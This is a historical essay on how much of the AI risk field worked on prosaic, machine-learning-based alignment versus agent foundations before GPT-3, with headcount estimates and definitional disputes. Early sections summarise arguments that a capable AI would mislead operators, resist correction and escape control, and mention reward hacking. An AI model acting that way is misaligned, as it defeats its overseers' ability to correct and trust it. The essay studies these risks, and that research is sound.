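# How central prosaic alignment was in the AI risk field before GPT-3 (2014–2020)

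## The two research traditions and the claim to be tested

Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align advanced artificial intelligence on the assumption that people will build it with existing machine-learning methods. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, coined the term in 2016. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators or users want. Under this definition, a system that prescribes the wrong drug while trying to cure a patient is incompetent rather than misaligned, because it is still pursuing the cure.

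The AI risk field consists of the people and organisations who say they work on reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Its oldest organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, founded in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005; it closed in 2024. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, and the AI developers OpenAI and DeepMind also had safety researchers. Technical AI safety is the field's work on designing and understanding AI systems, as opposed to policy or strategy.

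A common account of this field holds that mathematicians studying idealised agents dominated it until OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, while the few people trying to align ordinary machine-learning systems worked at its edge. In this account, language models then vindicated those few. At least one written history dates the shift earlier. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes largely theoretical work up to 2014 and increasingly empirical work soon afterwards.

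### Why people feared misaligned AI

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) granted that an artificial system would have no evolved lust for power. But they argued that it would still have a goal, and that nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources, including those people now use. Being switched off or reprogrammed would also usually get in the way of the goal. So a system far more capable than its operators would, by default, have reasons to take resources, mislead the operators and resist correction, whatever it was built to do.

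Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent system that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Burden explains that asking for only a million paperclips does not help much, because the system can never be quite certain of its count and so has a reason to keep building more counting machinery. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* uses a similar example, the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia* to fill a cauldron.

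The underlying worry had a little empirical support. Soares and Fallenstein cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program produced a circuit that met the stated criterion by using the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the board would never have revealed this solution.

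Burden credits Ben Garfinkel with the objection that facts about most possible designs are weak evidence about the designs engineers will choose. Most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave some of them open, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut. If AI improves gradually, developers may see bad behaviour in weak systems and design it out of strong ones. Garfinkel's objection shifts the question from goals in general to how people will actually build AI, and the field's two main research traditions started with different assumptions about that.

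### Training by reward and training on text

In machine learning, engineers write a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the program scores well, so nobody has to write out its behaviour by hand. Reinforcement learning trains by reward. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Formally, the procedure searches for the behaviour that maximises the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, the sum of the rewards over T steps. During the 2010s, programs trained with reinforcement learning reached human-level play on most Atari games and beat a world champion at Go. Games come with a score, but a task like "Run this company as its owners would wish" does not, so whoever trains a system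 for it has to choose a measurable stand-in.

A language model is trained to predict the next word of a passage, which takes a great deal of text but no labels or rewards. Until about 2020, getting such a model to do anything useful usually required fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands of labelled examples of one task.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model. Models of this type had grown from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion by early 2020. Instead of fine-tuning GPT-3, the team put an instruction, and sometimes a few worked examples, into the text that the model was to continue. It answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly from the instruction alone and 71.2% after seeing several examples, which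 equalled or beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. It still did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. But a single model would now attempt translation, arithmetic or a news article when asked in English, so whether a language model did what the user meant became a practical question.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making. The name is mainly associated with MIRI, which used it from 2016 for its agenda, a published set of shared research problems. A good starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and drops the programs that are inconsistent with its observations so far. It gives each remaining program q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the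 program's length in bits, so a program one bit shorter gets twice the weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

No computer can run AIXI. For the theorists' purposes, a more serious defect, which Demski and Garrabrant (2018) emphasized in *Embedded Agents*, is that AIXI stands outside its world, like a person playing a video game through a controller, whereas a robot is part of the world it acts on. The robot is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it, and the world may contain copies of the robot.

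One of the simplest unsolved problems in Soares and Fallenstein involves a program playing against a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each serves one year in prison if both cooperate and two years if both defect, while a lone defector goes free and the other player serves three. Now suppose a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself. Under ordinary causal reasoning, the program treats its opponent's move as fixed, and defecting saves it a year whatever that move is. So the program defects, its copy does the same, and each serves two years. But the two programs are identical and always make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better.

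A theory that gets this right has to work out what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not actually give, and nobody had a satisfactory way to do that. It was also unclear what should count as a copy, such as whether the same algorithm in another programming language would qualify, or an opponent that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

Soares and Fallenstein thought such puzzles mattered in practice, since real systems will deal with others who can partly predict them. Their larger reason was an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. That player is impossible to build, but programmers can learn from its description what a real chess program is approximating. Soares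 and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent system. They also conceded that some people found their problems closer to general AI theory than to alignment.

### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Christiano had contributed to this work himself. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2014 MIRI technical report of his on probability and logic, and a paper on cooperation between programs in the prisoner's dilemma that he wrote with several MIRI researchers. On 19 November 2016, while finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, he published an essay arguing for a different priority.

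Christiano asked readers to consider "prosaic AGI", artificial general intelligence built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Such a system could do roughly the whole range of things people can do. He thought reinforcement learning was the most likely route. Researchers could already write code that might, with enough computing power and adjustment, become a superhuman reward-seeker, but they had no comparable code for making such a system pursue its owners' values. His example was an automated company trained to maximise profit. Shareholders and the law can keep it in check while it is weak, but a much stronger one could manipulate people, influence governments and escape its owners' control to increase its profit.

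Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%, and concluded that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research at the time. Because 10% is a modest figure, his conclusion also depends on several other arguments. AGI would more likely be prosaic if it came soon, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if advanced AI arrived within fifteen years as it would be if AI came later. He also expected whatever AGI people did build to share many techniques with prosaic AGI, so the work would carry over.

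The remaining argument was that waiting would gain little. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends on an unknown detail of the final system, and the most likely version of that detail has a one-in-four chance of being correct. Someone who prepares for that version will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the detail in advance could speed up the research at most fourfold.

Christiano reported that some researchers, "especially at MIRI", believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They thought safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and that a world that built AGI without it would be in serious trouble. He answered that a claim of impossibility has to cover every method anyone might invent, and that he had seen no argument that came close to doing so. He added that if the pessimists were right, this was worth establishing, because the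 world would then have to rely on coordination rather than on catching up later. The disagreement persisted nearly three years later, when *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) listed his differences with MIRI researchers, including his view that the evidence did not justify confident pessimism.

The essay gives the common story some support, though less than it might seem. Christiano urges that prosaic alignment should be the largest focus, so he presumably thought it was not yet. But MIRI could expect prosaic alignment to fail without considering it peripheral, and Christiano's remark about MIRI does not show how many researchers elsewhere shared its view.

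### Events from 2014 to 2020

Most of these dates come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument about misaligned AI to a wide public.
- 23 December 2014: MIRI released the technical agenda that it later renamed "Agent Foundations", as MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) records.
- 2015: OpenAI began work.
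- 21 June 2016: Researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- 27 July 2016: MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which was to take about half its research time, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016).
- August 2016: CHAI opened under the computer scientist Stuart Russell.
- 19 November 2016: Christiano published his essay on prosaic AGI.
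- 10 July 2018: The Alignment Forum, a curated online forum where researchers post much of their alignment work, opened in a test version. It succeeded a forum devoted to agent foundations, and opened fully on 29 October.
- 22 November 2018: MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private by default.
- 14 February 2019: OpenAI unveiled GPT-2, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse.
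- May 2020: OpenAI published GPT-3.

### Three senses and three claims

Much of the disagreement about how central prosaic alignment was comes from using one name for bodies of work of very different sizes. The broadest is machine-learning-based alignment work, which includes any technical AI safety research on systems trained by machine learning, whether or not it was done with AGI in mind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the standard example. It lists five practical research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems, including how to keep a system from causing harmful side effects.

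Prosaic alignment in Christiano's strict sense is narrower. It aims to align advanced AI and assumes that existing methods will produce such AI. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) comes close to this sense. It sets out a research direction for creating agents that act on their users' intentions, and it draws on MIRI's writings as well as Christiano's. The strict sense differs from the broad one mainly in the researcher's purpose, which may not be clear from a title or abstract.

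Language-model alignment is narrower still, covering only work on making systems trained on text follow human intent. Christiano went to OpenAI after his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In 2016, though, he had expected the dangerous systems to be reward-trained, so prosaic alignment and language-model alignment began separately even in his own career.

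The common story contains three separate claims. One is that before GPT-3, work on machine-learning systems had only a small share of the field's people, money and papers. Because some researchers moved between projects, full-time equivalents (FTE) measure staffing better than headcounts do. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE.

Another claim is that colleagues regarded the work as marginal. The number of people doing the work does not settle this, because a small group can hold everyone's attention and a large one can publish for years in venues that the rest of the field does not read. Surveys and interviews from the time are more direct evidence of the work's standing than staff numbers are.

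The last claim is that language models caused the work to become central. For language-model alignment, this is close to true by definition, since there was little reason to align text systems before they could do much. If the work is defined broadly, this is a substantive historical claim, and it is false if machine-learning work already had a large share of the field before May 2020, or if later growth only continued an earlier trend.

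## Disputes over what counted as alignment research

Any estimate of how much of the field did machine-learning-based work depends on which people and papers are counted as part of the field. Between 2017 and 2020, people who tried to decide this used at least four criteria: why researchers had done the work, whether they called it AI safety, what problem it addressed, and whether it might help regardless of its purpose. The choice matters for the history of prosaic alignment because most of the doubtful cases involve machine learning. Thousands of academics studied the reliability of neural networks for commercial or scientific reasons, while far fewer people outside the field worked on anything like MIRI's agenda.

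### Motive and self-description

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) collected research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its purpose was partly to let donors compare organisations. It included a paper only if concern about transformative AI directly motivated the work and the contents bore on the safety problem. It left out papers that would probably have been written without that concern.

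Riedel and Deibel left out papers that were merely relevant to safety because there were far too many of them. They cited work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network misreads them. Researchers had many reasons to study these that were unrelated to transformative AI. Riedel and Deibel also generally left out papers on self-driving cars. They generally included work on the foundations of decision theory for AGI, and they listed agent foundations as technical safety research alongside alignment and robustness.

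A paper could count as alignment research without mentioning transformative AI, since some authors avoid the subject for the sake of appearances. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) reviewed earlier research agendas and found no direct discussion of existential risk in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, either of MIRI's agendas or the 2018 agenda on reward modeling. The allowance was sensible, because requiring papers to discuss existential risk directly would exclude even MIRI's 2014 agenda, which warns of "catastrophic damage".

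But the allowance means classifiers must guess at a motive that a paper's authors may have hidden. Riedel and Deibel called such judgements "inherently subjective" and gave ambiguous papers a separate tag. They also warned that borderline papers, such as those on interpretability (research into how neural networks reach their outputs), attract wider audiences and can dominate a ranking by citations.

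For AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Seb Farquhar counted projects that identified themselves as focused on AI safety, or that people in the field identified to him as such. Where an organisation had only a partial focus on AI safety, he estimated the fraction from its projects. He left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, partly because mainstream computer science is much harder to assess for relevance and its budgets are harder to find. Farquhar thought his data represented "moderately-well" the people who explicitly saw themselves as working on AI safety.

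Self-description suits budgets and staff lists, where the unit is an organisation or a person, but it makes the count depend on who was giving out grants. Farquhar included academics with grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that began funding AI safety research in 2015. A professor who studied how robots learn goals from people could therefore be counted after winning a grant, without changing their research.

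### Christiano's narrow definition

In a short essay in April 2018, Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. By this definition, whether work counts as alignment research depends on the problem it addresses, regardless of the researcher's motive or employer.

This definition excludes much safety research, such as work on making a system more accurate or containing it so securely that it could not do harm even if it wanted to. Christiano had previously called his subject "AI control", following Bostrom. He changed the name after some people objected to it and Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested "alignment" in a 2017 email discussion.

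Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about these problems, replied that MIRI had already been using "alignment" more broadly. He thought that two crucial problems fell outside Christiano's version: helping people understand their own values, and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. He argued that anyone who adopted the narrow term and then called alignment the most urgent problem would be ranking those two problems lower without arguing for it. Christiano agreed that definitions should not settle priorities, and said he should not have written that the excluded problems were much less urgent. He kept the definition so that he could discuss the problems separately.

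The definition does not favour either of the field's two research traditions. It does not mention machine learning, and Christiano told Dai that essentially all of MIRI's work seemed to fit. Under his reading, proving theorems about idealised agents counted as alignment research in 2018, but making an image classifier harder to fool did not. "Alignment" in this sense is therefore not interchangeable with "prosaic alignment", though some people use the terms that way.

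### Relevance whatever the motive

Critch and Krueger took the most inclusive approach. They examined 29 research directions, choosing each for its potential to improve existential safety, by which they meant preventing human extinction. They expected researchers to pursue many of these directions for unrelated reasons. They thought the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity, but that some solutions to those systems' safety problems might also work on stronger systems. Other solutions would fail on stronger systems and could give people a false sense of security. They thought finding out which techniques would generalise was itself a useful research problem.

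They also argued that AI could become unstoppable without reaching human-level intelligence. If so, present systems are closer to dangerous ones than the usual talk of superintelligence implies, and more ordinary research becomes relevant.

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to quantify such research in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). Organisations and donors had been treating AI safety as extremely neglected. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, for example, had estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people were working on it. Leech thought that such figures missed academics who were doing useful work under other names. He compared these academics with what he called "EA safety", after the effective altruism movement: MIRI, FHI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of EA safety work took place at universities,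 and he counted that work only as EA safety to avoid double-counting.

The model starts with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which Leech put at 84,000 to 103,000. He divided their work into a share C on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, and a share S on short-term safety. Some capabilities work is also safety work. Robustness is the usual example, because a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both unsafe and bad at its job. Leech called this overlapping fraction of capabilities work CS. He then needed SL, the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. The relevant share of academic AI research is

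SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the relevant workforce. Leech then counted only a fifth of that total, because he assumed this work was 80% less effective than work aimed explicitly at AGI.

In an invented example, 90,000 academics do 90% of their work on capabilities and 10% on short-term safety. Five percent of the capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, and 10% of all short-term safety work carries over to the long term. SR is then 0.0045 + 0.01, or 1.45%, which is equivalent to 1,305 people, or 261 after the discount. Leech noted that a 2019 review of the field by a writer known as Larks covered about 110 AI researchers, so academia would be contributing more than twice as much as they do. If only 2% of short-term safety work carried over, the 261 would fall to 52, and academia would be contributing less than those researchers.

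Leech was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in his estimate of it, which he meant as a lower bound. The estimate left out industry, every discipline except computer science, and advantages of universities such as experienced supervisors and government funding. He justified the steep discount by citing paperwork, pressure to publish quickly, and conformity.

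The dispute about prosaic alignment affects the model through the carry-over fraction SL. This fraction rests on what Leech called the mid-term safety hypothesis, that at least some work on current systems will transfer to aligning AGI. Christiano had assumed much the same in 2016, when he expected AGI to share many techniques with existing machine learning. Someone who believed that only agent foundations could produce real alignment would set SL near zero, which would remove nearly all of Leech's academics from the count. People on opposite sides of the dispute would therefore also disagree about how much alignment research existed.

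Leech found nine examples of academic work with alignment implications without searching systematically. They included adversarial training and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goals from their behaviour. They also included AIXI, the idealised agent from which much of agent foundations starts. Counting work regardless of motive therefore adds academics to both agent foundations and machine learning, though it must add far more to machine learning.

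### Was the discount large enough?

Most people who replied to Leech accepted that some academic work helped. Their main complaint was the 80% discount, which several thought was much too small.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought there was something like a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He suspected that alignment needed focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would rarely make progress on its core problems. He guessed that EA safety accounted for about 70% of the total once the work was weighted by value. Reaching that share with the first set of invented figures above would take a discount of about 96%. Shlegeris also objected that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, then named two from EA safety in 2019 alone that seemed more significant.

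Vojta Kovařík thought the loss from working on a relevant topic without having catastrophic risk in mind might be only 10%, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. He saw this as a reason to interest academics in the risk, and certainly not to ignore them. Another commenter argued that the academic contribution might even be negative, because most mainstream AI research advances capabilities at least as much as safety. Counting academic researchers at a discount cannot capture that possibility, since a discount can only shrink their contribution towards zero.

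Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that almost every cause receives indirect help of this kind. Another commenter compared counting it to calling animal welfare well staffed because many academics study animals. This is a good objection to using Leech's total to measure neglect, at least when comparing causes, but a weaker objection to using it to describe who was doing relevant research.

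Leech later reviewed his own post and concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He had asked critics for a better measure than headcount, but nobody seems to have supplied one. When 80,000 Hours published a new estimate of the size of the AI risk workforce in 2023, it kept his method but changed the proportion of academic work it counted as relevant, to fit its own definitions.

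The strongest reason to doubt Leech's total is Shlegeris's argument that people seldom solve hard problems by working on other ones. Nobody in the exchange had much evidence either way. But even if the total is cut heavily, many people were doing some kind of machine-learning safety work, and they matter to the broad version of the question of how central such work was.

### Critch's ranking of research areas

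Researchers also disagreed sharply about how to rank research areas by relevance. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave ten existing areas scores out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. Learning human preferences, which was central to Christiano's programme, got 1, as did robustness to conditions that differ from those in training. Agent foundations got 3, fairness in machine learning 6, and interpretability and accountability 8 each.

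Critch gave preference learning a low score because he expected companies to develop it anyway, to sell products and target advertising. He also thought progress in alignment would help them deploy powerful systems sooner, leaving less time for international treaties. About half his motivation for writing was the worry that alignment research dealt mostly with one person instructing one AI system, and so neglected how many people and systems would coexist. He scored fairness and accountability well because that research develops technical answers to demands that governments may later make of AI companies.

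Christiano disputed this in the comments. He wrote that AI systems might competently pursue things nobody wants, and that giving developers better control over what their systems are trying to do directly reduces that risk. He also doubted that the only effect of making systems more reliable would be to bring them to market sooner. If companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, some of the gain should show up as safer products. Critch replied that deployment decisions depend mainly on reliability, so progress on it mostly leads to earlier release.

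Critch's ranking also scored how neglected each area was. Preference learning fell from 5 out of 10 in 2015 to 1 in 2020, while agent foundations fell only from 9 to 8. He guessed that MIRI's small staff produced about half of the world's progress in agent foundations. These scores are some evidence against the idea that agent foundations was crowding out everything else, but they cover research worldwide. Advertisers' interest in preferences lowered the neglect score for preference learning, and that interest is little evidence of what people in the AI risk field were doing.

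### Eight works under four rules

The table below applies the four rules to eight works, two of them from agent foundations. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, gives a way to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares circulated by 2017 and published in 2020, concerns decisions by agents whose choices others can predict.

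The other six, which include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, are machine-learning-based work in the broad sense. Anish Athalye and colleagues made physical objects that fool image classifiers in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, models a robot that must learn a person's goals while helping them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues, shows what the parts of an image network respond to. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a fairness test for classifiers in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

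The verdicts are based on the wording of the rules, not on the tags that Riedel and Deibel gave to individual papers. The last column gives Critch's scores for the research areas, and he did not score the works themselves.

| Work | Motive | Self-description | Christiano's 2018 definition | Relevance (Critch's score for the area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* | Out | Out | Out | In (1/10) |
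| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | In | In | In | In (1/10) |
| *Logical Induction* | In | In | Disputable | In (3/10) |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | In | In | Partly in | In (1/10 to 4/10) |
| *Feature Visualization* | Borderline | Borderline | Disputable | In (8/10) |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | In | In | In | In (1/10) |
| *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* | Out | Out | Out | In (6/10) |
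| *Cheating Death in Damascus* | In | In | Disputable | In (3/10) |

Only the two works on learning goals from people clearly count as alignment research under every definition. The papers on adversarial examples and fairness count only if motive is ignored. *Feature Visualization* is doubtful on motive, because plenty of people wanted to understand image networks for other reasons. It is also doubtful under Christiano's definition, since looking inside a network may help someone check what the system is trying to do without changing it. The two agent-foundations papers fit that definition if one accepts Christiano's remark about MIRI's work, though by the wording alone they look more like research on reasoning well. *Concrete Problems* is a mixed case under the same definition. Reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in its reward, concerns what the system is trying to do, but a failure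 in unfamiliar conditions may be a mistake by a system with the right aim.

Classifying the works by motive and by self-description gives the same result for all eight. The results would differ for a paper on an ordinary machine-learning problem by someone employed to do AI safety, or for one by an academic who worried about AI risk but didn't mention it.

The share of machine-learning work varies considerably with the definition of alignment research. Three of the five works that qualify by motive are machine-learning work, excluding the borderline case. Six of the eight that qualify by relevance are. Under a strict reading of Christiano's definition, every work that qualifies even partly is machine-learning work. These eight works were chosen to test the boundaries, so they cannot be used to estimate the real share, but the same choice of definition applies to several hundred papers.

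None of the four rules identifies prosaic alignment in Christiano's strict sense, because none depends on what the researchers expected advanced AI to look like. Of the eight works, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* fits that sense best, because it used existing methods and Christiano's stated purpose was to align advanced systems built with them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses alignment without assuming that existing methods will lead to AGI. *Feature Visualization* used existing methods, but could have come from researchers who never thought about AGI.

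## Counts of researchers

Several people counted AI risk researchers between 2016 and 2020, usually to show how few there were, but hardly any broke the count down by agenda. The nearest substitute is to sort researchers by employer, separating MIRI from the company and university groups. This gives rough shares for machine-learning-based alignment work in the broad sense. No headcount from the period separates out prosaic alignment in Christiano's strict sense, or language-model alignment.

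### The end of 2016

Farquhar wrote in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* that MIRI and FHI did almost all the work on AI safety in 2014. FHI focused on broad strategic questions, and MIRI followed a technical agenda with little emphasis on deep learning.

By the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows and was still the largest technical group. Farquhar thought DeepMind probably came second, with 3 to 4 full-time equivalents, and that OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning group, probably had 0.5 to 1.5. The MIRI figure is a count of staff. He based the company estimates on anecdotal information about hiring, which DeepMind had not confirmed, and on conversations with some of the companies' researchers and people elsewhere about how much time each person spent on safety.

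The companies had 3.5 of 10.5 FTE (33%) at the lower ends of these ranges and 5.5 of 12.5 (44%) at the upper ends. So if everyone at MIRI did agent foundations, that tradition had a majority among these four groups at the end of 2016, though not an overwhelming one.

But MIRI had announced that July that its new machine-learning agenda would take about half its research time. Counting 3.5 of its seven fellows as machine-learning researchers gives 7 out of 10.5 (67%) with the lower company figures and 9 out of 12.5 (72%) with the higher ones. With the lower figures, machine learning would still make up half the total if MIRI spent only a quarter of its time on it, and with the higher figures 11% would be enough. The 2016 result therefore depends mostly on how MIRI's seven fellows divided their time.

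Farquhar does not make clear whether the 0.5 to 1.5 FTE covers OpenAI and Google Brain together or each separately. If it covers each separately, the companies' share would rise to between 36% and 50%, and the share with half of MIRI's effort included would rise to between 68% and 75%, so the ambiguity makes little difference.

The estimate's timing and coverage matter more. Most of DeepMind's new safety researchers arrived at the end of the year, so the companies' average share over 2016 was lower than these figures. The total also leaves out university researchers. CHAI had opened that August, and Farquhar estimated that more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes in 2016. He described the academic technical work, mostly funded by Future of Life Institute grants, as very diverse, but did not give a headcount. If most of those academics worked on machine-learning systems,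 the shares above are too low.

### 2017

In 2017, 80,000 Hours put the total number of people working to make AI safe at fewer than 100 and gave no breakdown.

Benjamin Todd gave a much lower figure in a 2022 Twitter thread. He thought there were about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each, and that the total had grown to 100 from about 30 in 2017. He later said that he had written the thread off the top of his head and had missed the latest year of growth. His figure of 30 for 2017 is consistent with the other estimate of fewer than 100, but the gap is wide enough to include many part-time researchers, strategists and academics.

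MIRI's share of Todd's 30 can be estimated from its fundraising posts. At the end of 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it was up eight research staff since the end of 2017, and that a ninth, due to start in February 2020, would bring the research team to 20. Subtracting nine from that 20 gives 11 for the end of 2017. If the "eight" refers to hires and some people left, the 2017 team was larger. MIRI also said donors had helped it double the team in two years, which points to about ten, so 11 should be close.

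MIRI's eleven research staff are 37% of Todd's 30, which leaves 19 people for every other group. The increase from Farquhar's seven may overstate MIRI's growth, because Farquhar counted research fellows and "research staff" may be a wider category.

### September 2018

In September 2018, Sören Mindermann, a machine-learning researcher, counted by hand 37 people with a safety focus, not including MIRI's staff, and another 38 who worked on safety part-time. He did not divide either group by agenda. But because he left MIRI out, it is possible to add MIRI's number from another source and repeat the calculation for 2016.

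MIRI wrote in a November 2018 fundraising appeal that it had gained two research staff since the end of 2017. It had announced both in a summer update on 1 September, so the team had about 13 members when Mindermann made his count. A third, the Haskell programmer Edward Kmett, joined later in 2018, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019).

Adding MIRI's 13 people to Mindermann's 37 gives 50, of whom 74% worked outside MIRI. This share changes little with the exact size of MIRI's team. It would be 79% with ten people at MIRI and 73% with 14. MIRI also hosted nine research interns in 2018 for an average of about two and a half months each, or nearly two full-time years in total. Including them would lower the share outside MIRI to about 71%.

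Counting the part-time researchers has the opposite effect. Nobody recorded how much time they spent on safety, but if they averaged half their time, they add 19 FTE, all outside MIRI.

| Date and assumption | Total FTE | MIRI | Share outside MIRI | Machine-learning share if half of MIRI's work counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016, lower company figures | 10.5 | 7 | 33% | 67% |
| End of 2016, higher company figures | 12.5 | 7 | 44% | 72% |
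| September 2018, people with a safety focus | 50 | 13 | 74% | 87% |
| September 2018, with part-time researchers at half time | 69 | 13 | 81% | 91% |

The last column is much less reliable for 2018 than for 2016. By 2018 MIRI had moved many of its staff to new research that it kept private, so its July 2016 plan gives little information about how they spent their time.

The share outside MIRI is also not the same as the machine-learning share, because some of Mindermann's 37 surely worked on theory. Even if nobody at MIRI did machine-learning work, at least half of the 50 people did unless more than 12 of the 37, about a third, worked on something else. That is possible, but at least one sizeable group among the 37, CHAI, worked largely on learning systems. Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student there, put its size at 8 to 11 people in 2018. If Mindermann counted all of them, they made up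 22% to 30% of his 37.

The recorded share of researchers outside MIRI rose from between 33% and 44% to 74% in under two years. Some of that increase must be real, since companies and universities were hiring, but the 2016 total covers only four organisations, while Mindermann tried to count everyone. Another 14 to 16 full-time researchers outside MIRI at the end of 2016 would bring that year's share up to 74% as well. There could easily have been that many, since more than 50 organisations were running AI safety programmes, although some of the programmes dealt with strategy or outreach.

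### 2019 and 2020

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech gave several overlapping counts, from 37 to 778, of the people he called "EA safety". Ninety-four people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and to his knowledge 37 of them worked on alignment full-time. A Google group for people interested in AI safety had 400 members, almost all of them junior. The AI Watch database, a public record of people in the field, had 778 names, including many inactive people and many who worked on other catastrophic risks.

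The count of 37 full-time authors is the most useful of these for comparison with other headcounts. Mindermann had also arrived at 37, but the match is a coincidence, because his figure excluded MIRI and Leech's did not. Leech did not say how many of his 37 worked on each agenda. A count of forum authors would be a poor guide to that anyway, since the Alignment Forum had grown out of a forum for agent foundations, and researchers at companies and universities could publish conference papers without posting there.

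Vox put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020 at about 50, but this was probably a rounded guess or covered a narrower group. MIRI had 20 research staff by that February, so Vox's figure would leave only 30 people elsewhere, fewer than the 37 that Mindermann had found outside MIRI two years earlier, even though company safety teams were growing. It would also give MIRI 40% of the field, a larger share than in 2018. If the number outside MIRI had stayed at 37, the total would have been 57, with 65% of the field working outside MIRI.

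Even so, by the eve of GPT-3 MIRI's research team had nearly tripled since the end of 2016, if fellows and research staff are comparable, and MIRI was probably still one of the largest groups in the field. But agent foundations did not account for most of this growth. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten people over two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI 2017). A year later, it told donors that it was still hiring for agent foundations, but much more slowly than for its new research.

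### Employers and agendas

By 2019, some researchers' agendas could not be inferred from their employers. Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI hired that year, planned to work on amplification, Christiano's proposal for training a strong AI system by having people answer questions with the help of weaker ones. He wanted to make sure that a system trained this way would adopt the intended goal. A count by employer would put him under agent foundations, although he planned to work on an approach to prosaic alignment.

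A count of researchers by employer would put Ramana Kumar, who worked at DeepMind, with machine learning. But he was also a MIRI research associate, and in *Thoughts on Human Models* he and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI urged the field to prioritize approaches that work without models of humans. Learning from human preferences, the most prominent machine-learning approach to alignment, depends on such models.

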